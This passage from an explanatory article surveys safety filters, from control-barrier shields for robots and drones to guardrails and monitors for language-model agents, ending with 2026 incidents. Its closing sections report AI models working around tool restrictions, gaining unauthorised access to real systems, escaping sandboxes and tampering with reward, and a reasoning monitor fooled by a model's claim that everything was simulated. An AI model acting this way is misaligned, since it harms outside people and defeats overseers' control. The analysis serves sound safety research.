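Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts every action that model predictive shielding accepts, provided gatekeeper looks at least one step ahead. It can accept more because it tests more possible switching times, and the researchers kept the extra computing time small by testing them in parallel. It still relies on the same fallback policy and model.

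A policy can also learn to need fewer overrides. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and in operation, so the policy learns from the consequences of each intervention and develops strategies that avoid unnecessary ones. A policy trained without the filter may keep proposing actions that the filter blocks. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) criticises the all-or-nothing way most filters intervene, and observes that researchers have paid little attention to this part of the design.

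### Training with a filter and removing it afterwards

A runtime filter needs accurate state estimates and enough computing power at every step, which is a problem for a humanoid robot with noisy sensors. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a filter and a penalty only during training, so that the policy learns to act safely without the filter.

Their filter works on a simplified model in which the policy directly chooses a velocity $v$. If $v$ breaks the barrier condition $\nabla h \cdot v \ge -\alpha h$, the nearest velocity that satisfies it is

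$$v_{\text{safe}} = v + \frac{-\alpha h - \nabla h \cdot v}{\|\nabla h\|^2}\, \nabla h.$$

This adds just enough velocity in the direction that increases $h$. The simulated robot moves at $v_{\text{safe}}$, and the policy's reward decreases as the violation and the correction get larger.

The theorem in the paper concerns what happens when a simulator applies this continuous-time rule in steps of length $\Delta t$. If the filtered system stays in some bounded region and $\Delta t$ is small enough, then after $k$ steps

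$$h(s_k) \ge (1-\alpha \Delta t)^k\, h(s_0) - \frac{\mu(\Delta t)}{\alpha \Delta t}.$$

The last term accounts for the error from taking finite steps and approaches zero as the steps get shorter. At any fixed step length, the bound still allows $h$ to be slightly negative, which means a small violation. The bound covers only the simplified model with the filter running, not the full robot or the learned policy without the filter.

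Yang and colleagues first tested the method on a point-like robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles, in 1,000 random environments:

| Training | Success with the filter running | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

A policy trained with a filter but no penalty does badly once the filter is gone. It never had to learn which of its proposals were unsafe, because the filter corrected them without penalizing it. Adding the penalty fixes most of this, but more than 7% of runs still fail without the filter, compared with 1% when it keeps running. With the penalty alone, 91.9% of runs succeed, only eight in a thousand fewer than with both. That difference could be chance, so the training filter may contribute little to the final policy's safety. The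 filter matters more when the motion is noisy, where 91.7% of runs succeed with both and 87.6% with the penalty alone. It also prevents collisions during training.

The researchers then trained a policy for a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in simulation and ran it on the real robot without a filter. The robot walked around obstacles even when its commands would have led it into them, and it climbed stairs 30 cm high on which a policy trained without the method stumbled. These results are impressive for a robot this complex, but they come from particular runs and don't guarantee safety in others.

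### Offering only safe actions

A designer can also remove unsafe actions from the agent's choices. Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) do this in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* for a simulated quadcopter drone that has to fly to a point and hover there. At each decision, the agent picks a set of gains from a table rather than setting the thrust itself. The gains determine how strongly a conventional controller reacts to each error. Every set in the table gives a stable controller, so the agent only has to learn which one works best at each moment.

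The researchers compared the trained policy with versions that chose some or all of their actions at random. They flew each policy in 40 simulated ten-second runs and saw no safety violations. The fully random policy changed gains an average of 987 times in 1,000 steps, while the trained policy changed them 27 times and earned more reward. With no failures in 40 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence.

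The proof does not establish the paper's claim that the drone stays in the safe set whatever sequence of gains the agent picks. It constructs a separate Lyapunov function for each set of gains. These functions have different invariant sets, so a state inside one set may lie outside another.

Switching between two stable controllers can make a system unstable. Suppose one controller pulls a vehicle towards its target like a weak spring, and the other like a spring four times as stiff, both with a little damping. Either one alone brings the vehicle to rest. But suppose the agent uses the weak spring whenever the vehicle moves away and the stiff spring whenever it returns. If we ignore the damping, a vehicle that passes the target at 1 m/s comes back through it at 2 m/s, then 4 m/s, and so on. To rule this out, the designer needs a single set that is invariant under every controller in the table,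 or a proven minimum time between switches. The researchers made the agent hold each choice for a fixed number of steps, but the theorem does not use this.

If the controllers in the table were proven to share an invariant set, this approach would need no filter during flight, and even random exploration would be safe. The agent could still do no better than the best combination of those controllers.

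### Errors that get past every filter

With a filter, engineers don't have to verify the learned policy, but they still have to verify the filter and everything it relies on. If the real brakes are weaker than the filter assumes, the filter lets the car get too close to the wall to stop. A rollout filter fails in the same way if its simulation uses too high a braking force.

A filtered agent is especially exposed to such errors. Nothing bad happens to it at the edge of the safe set during training, so it learns to go there if that is where it earns the most reward. A small error in the edge's position can then cause a crash. The designer can move the edge inwards as a precaution, but the agent then earns less reward.

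Wrong sensor readings have a similar effect. If the distance sensor reads 3 m too long, the filter uses 40 m when the wall is only 37 m away, and the car hits it at 5.5 m/s even with perfect brakes. If the designer knows the error never exceeds 3 m, the filter can test the worst distance consistent with the reading and brake 3 m earlier. The errors of a camera system that has to recognise objects are much harder to limit in this way. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep the system out of every state marked as a collision, but can't ensure that the vision system classifies an object correctly.

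The guarantee also no longer holds if disturbances exceed the assumed bound. The quadcopter's theorem, for example, assumes a limit on how abruptly the planned path may change but does not account for wind. If a gust pushes the system out of the kernel, the filter has no safe action to substitute, so the designer has to decide in advance what it should do. Könighofer and colleagues suggest taking a fixed emergency action, such as braking or landing, or allowing only the least risky action available.

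Hsu and colleagues recommend using an operational design domain to state the conditions under which a guarantee holds. The term comes from self-driving cars, where it means the roads, weather and traffic that a system is built to handle. The failure set needs the same care, because if it omits a failure, training with the filter will not reveal the omission unless the reward happens to penalise that failure.

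## Whether the idea carries over to language models and general AI agents

The filters described so far protect cars, drones and simulated robots, whose designers know roughly how the machine moves and what counts as a crash. A language-model agent is a program that writes text and uses some of that text to operate tools, such as a web browser or a file system. A designer has to decide what the agent's states, actions and failures are before defining a safe set for it.

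### The same parts for an agent that writes text

| Part | Braking car | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | Distance and speed | The text so far, the files and accounts its tools can reach, and the outside world |
| Action | Braking or accelerating | A message or a tool call, such as clicking a button |
| Dynamics | Laws of motion | How software and people respond |
| Disturbance | A wet road | Users, websites and other programs |
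| Failure | Hitting the wall | An overdrawn account, lost data, an injured person |

The text is the easy part of the state because the designer can record all of it, and each step only adds the agent's words and the tools' replies to the end. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are $10^{5000}$ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, so no computer could run the deletion algorithm on them. The text also leaves out much of what determines whether an action is safe. For example, deleting old files is disastrous if there is no backup, and the text may not show whether there is one.

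The idea carries over well to some tasks. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) tests an agent that has to get a shopping cart under a $50 budget before checkout and can remove at most five items. Suppose it has two removals left and the items cost $30, $25, $20, $12 and $10. Removing the two most expensive items leaves $42. If the agent removes the $10 item first, the lowest total it can still reach is $57, by removing the $30 item next. The cart is therefore already outside the viability kernel, although the agent hasn't bought anything yet. With $k$ removals left, a cart is in the kernel exactly when its total without the $k$ most expensive items is within the budget. A check that only looks for dangerous words would not flag the removal of the $10 item.

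### The argument for borrowing from control theory

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, argue that whether an AI system's output is harmful depends on what people do with it. For example, a child asks a chatbot for help making popcorn. The advice to put a bowl in the microwave is harmless in itself, but the child may pick a metal bowl. A filter that predicted the child's possible actions would change the advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

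They distinguish a person's values, which the system should pursue as an objective, from critical needs, such as not being injured or financially ruined, which are constraints. Safety means meeting those needs at all times. Let $z$ be the system's internal representation of the conversation and $\ell(z)$ a margin that is negative in failure. The safety value is

$$V(z_0) = \max_{\pi} \; \min_{\text{human}} \; \min_{t \ge 0} \; \ell(z_t).$$

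This is the worst-moment score from reachability analysis, with the person as the disturbance. The person may take any action that the designer considers plausible. If the fallback policy is safe from the starting state and the monitor correctly predicts when that policy will remain safe, the filtered system never enters its failure set, whatever the language model proposes.

Bajcsy and Fisac also argue that detecting an unsafe input is not enough, because the system then needs something safe to do. Pandya and colleagues, who include Bajcsy and Fisac, add that refusing to act can itself be dangerous, for instance when an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle. Bajcsy and Fisac expect safeguards to improve as AI does, because a more capable model can predict what people will do and recognise hazards more reliably.

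The theorem covers only failures that the system recognises. If it mistakes the bowl for a ceramic one, it can stay in its safe set while the microwave catches fire. Bajcsy and Fisac's equation for computing $V$ also averages over what the system observes next, so a likely good observation can offset an unlikely bad one. They expect only statistical assurances in the foreseeable future, which still allow rare catastrophes.

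### A guardrail that steers instead of refusing

Pandya and colleagues built such a filter, called ReGuard. In their main experiment, a language model steers a simulated car past obstacles. At each step it reads a description of the car's position, heading and distances to obstacles and road edges, then chooses to steer left, go straight or steer right. The margin is the car's distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge.

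ReGuard is a language model with one billion parameters, very small by current standards. The researchers trained it with the discounted safety equation of Fisac and colleagues, so that it learns both a safety value for each action and a recovery policy. They then put the recovery policy in full control of the car and compared it with several alternatives:

| Policy in control | Reached the goal | Failed |
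|---|---|---|
| Controller that sees the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Language model trained on that controller's choices | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Language model trained on another model's safety ratings | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The two models trained on labels differ mainly in the quality of those labels. The model whose labels reflected what would happen to the car learned to drive almost as well as the exact controller, while the model whose labels were assigned by another language model failed in more than half of its runs. GPT-4o and GPT-5 are now far behind the best models, so their results are a poor guide to what an untrained guardrail could do today.

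As a monitor, ReGuard approved 99% of the actions after which its own recovery policy would succeed, but flagged only 56% of those after which the policy would fail. Because it missed the other 44%, it can't guarantee safety, even if it is useful on average.

In another test, three other language models drove, and ReGuard's only role was to override them. It was compared with a monitor modelled on LlamaGuard, a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. This monitor had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation when it detected danger, which is impossible on a real road. Giving it a good recovery policy barely helped, because it had learned to recognise actions that cause a crash at the next step, and by then the car was often already outside the kernel. ReGuard had learned to detect danger earlier, and it had the highest success rate with all three drivers.

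In a third test, the filter could only advise a simulated driver. The researchers gave the filter the correct manoeuvre, so its task was to get the driver to follow it. Failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%, but only from 67.8% to 57.1% when the driver ignored advice that didn't sound urgent. On the shopping task, ReGuard and GPT-4o each stayed within budget for seven of eight starting carts, but eight carts are too few to show whether one is better.

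Pandya and colleagues note that their method needs a simulator that reliably labels outcomes as safe or unsafe. Such simulators exist for cars and shopping carts, but many other agent tasks have none.

### Barrier functions on a model's internal state

Another approach applies the control theory inside the model. While a language model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the hidden state, for every token. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, train a classifier $h$ to be nonnegative on hidden states from safe answers and negative on those from unsafe ones, then use it as a barrier function. If the hidden state $z_t$ falls on the unsafe side, the program looks for the change $u$ closest to the one the model was about to make that satisfies

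$$\nabla h(z_t) \cdot u \ge -\alpha\, h(z_t).$$

It replaces the hidden state with the corrected one, and the model continues from there. In tests with four model families and ten kinds of attack, this substantially reduced how often attackers obtained unsafe answers. The correction was also 58 to 79 times faster than the closest earlier method's.

Tran and colleagues state that any guarantee depends on the learned barrier capturing the intended safety property. This is uncertain because the training labels mark every token in an unsafe answer as unsafe, even those in a harmless opening sentence. The method also assumes that it can move the hidden state freely, which is true for one correction. But the network then computes the next hidden state itself, and the barrier condition doesn't limit how far that state can jump. The invariance proof for continuous motion therefore doesn't show that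 a whole answer stays safe.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a more general approach that builds every safety guarantee from three components. A world model describes how the AI system affects its environment, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the braking car, the world model is the equations of motion, the specification is the ban on hitting the wall, and the verifier supplies the proof that the car never leaves the set $d \ge v^2/(2b)$. The verifier may provide an upper bound on the probability of a violation instead of a full proof.

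*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that guaranteeing safety does not require a model of the whole world, which nobody could build. The model only has to cover effects relevant to the specification, and where possible it should overestimate the range of outcomes. This argument works well for a drone that must stay out of certain airspace, but it is much weaker for a general assistant that must never contribute to serious harm, because the relevant effects then include whatever people do with its answers.

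Another objection is that the proof is about the world model, not the world itself. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of a violation is at most one in a million if the model is right, and there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. The overall bound is then about 1%, and a better proof would hardly improve it. Using several world models, which the proposal allows, helps if at least one is accurate and the system is safe under all of them.

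Specifications raise the same difficulty. The proposal allows a set of specifications or a probability distribution over them, so a designer who is unsure exactly what to forbid can require the system to satisfy several versions. But if none of them forbids breaking the vase, the system may still break it.

### What is missing for deception and misuse

A proof of invariance needs a state that the filter can observe, a failure set that somebody can write down, and a bound on what the rest of the world may do. Overspending a budget meets all three conditions, but deception and misuse do not.

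No observable state shows whether a language model is deceiving someone. A false statement could be a lie or a mistake, depending on what the model represents internally, which nobody can yet read reliably. Whether the statement deceives anyone also depends on what the listener believes. This makes the failure set hard to define too, because a rule against every statement that might mislead someone would forbid most conversation.

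Designers can still ban particular acts, for example with a filter that stops an agent from editing its own logs. Case studies on the Alignment Science Blog of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describe simulated agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. Anthropic presents these cases as concrete failures that developers can measure and build safeguards against. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes 25 real incidents with elements of both overreach and deception. No agent in these incidents effectively disabled monitors or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all.

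The main gap for misuse is the bound on what people may do. A locksmith and a burglar can ask the same question about a lock, and an agent that sees only the question has to treat them alike. If the designer assumes that users might do anything, the agent has to withhold a lot of useful information, but a guarantee that assumes honest users doesn't cover the burglar. Using Bajcsy and Fisac's set of plausible human actions requires the designer to state this assumption, but doesn't determine which assumption is right. A user can also split a harmful project across several conversations so that no single one reveals it.

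### An accurate reward model can still produce a bad policy

Many language models learn from human judgements through a second network. People rate or compare answers, the second network learns to predict their judgements, and developers then train the language model to maximise the prediction. The learned reward $\hat r$ is never exactly the true reward $r$. Its average error on the training answers is

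$$\varepsilon = E_{\text{data}}\big[\, |r - \hat r| \,\big].$$

A policy's regret is how far its true return falls short of the best possible return. A small error doesn't guarantee a small regret, because training the policy changes which answers it gives. Researchers call this the error–regret mismatch.

Suppose an honest answer deserves 8 points and the reward model gives it 8. One training answer in 10,000 uses a trick that deserves 0, but the reward model gives it 10. The average error over the training answers is only 0.001 points. A policy that maximises the learned reward uses the trick every time, so its regret is 8 points, the largest possible in this example.

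A guarantee is possible if neither the best policy nor the trained one gives any answer more than $\kappa$ times as often as it occurs in the data. Each policy's average score under the learned reward then differs from its average score under the true reward by at most $\kappa\varepsilon$. Since the trained policy scores at least as high as the best policy under the learned reward, its regret is at most $2\kappa\varepsilon$. In the example, $\kappa$ is 10,000 and the bound is 20 points, which is useless on a ten-point scale.

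Developers therefore usually penalise the language model for moving away from its original behaviour. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy gives each answer with probability proportional to its original probability times $e^{\hat r/\beta}$. If the original model used the trick once in 10,000 answers, then with the same reward model, the trained model uses it in about 0.5% of answers at $\beta = 0.5$, 69% at $\beta = 0.2$, and almost all at $\beta = 0.1$.

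A learned safety margin has the same problem, because an agent that relies on it tends to choose actions whose safety it overestimates.

### Safety gates for robots that language models control

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures how often leading models cause harm when they control a robot arm. Its benchmark, RoboRisk, has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical robot. Some instructions are harmful in themselves, such as putting a phone in water. In other tasks, the danger is along the robot's path, appears partway through (a cat jumps into the basket), comes from a note with malicious instructions, or depends on something the user said earlier. A run counts as harmful if harm occurs or the robot creates a clear risk of it, for example by carrying a knife over someone's hand.

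A conventional collision filter would miss many of these hazards, since a collision-free path can still end with the phone in the water. Zhu and colleagues instead added three gates, which use a fast model and the current camera images to score the task, each proposed action and each hard-to-reverse operation. A gate blocks anything that scores too low, and the planning model must then propose an alternative. The planning model also receives the written safety policy that the gates use.

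| Planning model | Harm in simulation: before / after | Harm on the physical robot: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% / 0.0% | 15.4% / 0.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% / 1.4% | 38.5% / 0.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% / 5.8% | 15.4% / 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% / 12.7% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | 23.1% / 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | not tested | 76.9% / 38.5% |

The gates did not reduce the robots' useful work overall. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra's rate of safe success rose from 79.0% to 80.8%. The safety improvements are large, but each physical result comes from only 13 runs. Even with no harm in 13 runs, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the gates from that of the written policy. In simulation, the task gate blocked about half of the harmful instructions, and GPT-6 Astra and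 GPT-6.1 Sol refused the rest.

Unlike control-theory filters, the gates have no fallback with a known safe set. When a gate rejects an action, the arm may be holding a knife above a hand, and the next move again depends on the planner. This works much better with a capable planner than with a weak one. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Luna caused part of their harm through unsteady movements, such as striking the table. A conventional filter on position and speed could help prevent such movements, so the two kinds of filter complement each other.

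### Reward as a cause of the 2026 incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described Claude working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool. In other cases, Claude exploited a software flaw or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. The known effects were minimal. More serious cases occurred in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off.

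This behaviour resembles that of the gridworld agents, which pursued the visible reward at the expense of everything the reward left out. But the resemblance doesn't show that reward maximisation caused the behaviour. A model could also go too far because it misjudged its situation, imitated persistent hackers in its training text, or followed unclear instructions.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The test prompts had falsely told the models that they had no internet access. Misunderstanding alone doesn't explain the worst case, because Claude Mythos 5 still attacked when researchers reran parts of it with stronger signs that the environment was real. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuing a task and to biased reasoning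 about whether the environment was real.

That biased reasoning is a problem for any filter that relies on the model's account of its state. One type of monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the worst incident, because it treated the claim that everything was simulated as true. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour in tests. Anthropic also believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Isolation provides the missing limit on what the agent can affect, and it doesn't rely on the agent's account of its state.

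*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the most direct evidence about reward. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which it could earn reward by cheating. In simulated tests, the model then broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. It had misbehaved less before this training. Because the experiment changed the training and compared the model's behaviour before and after, it is good evidence that rewarding cheating can make a model willing to do harm for the sake of a task.

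It is weaker evidence about the real incidents. The researchers chose all 80 environments for their flaws, whereas a review of Anthropic's production environments flagged just over 10%, for problems including broken tasks as well as cheating. Anthropic suspects that remaining flaws contributed to the incidents but doesn't consider cheating in training their sole cause. Its September assessment found no single root cause, and biased reasoning did not become more common during reinforcement learning. Adding environments designed to teach better behaviour made biased reasoning less common, so reinforcement learning can also reduce the problem. To find out how much flawed rewards contributed to a particular incident, researchers would have to retrain the same model without the flawed environments and repeat the test.
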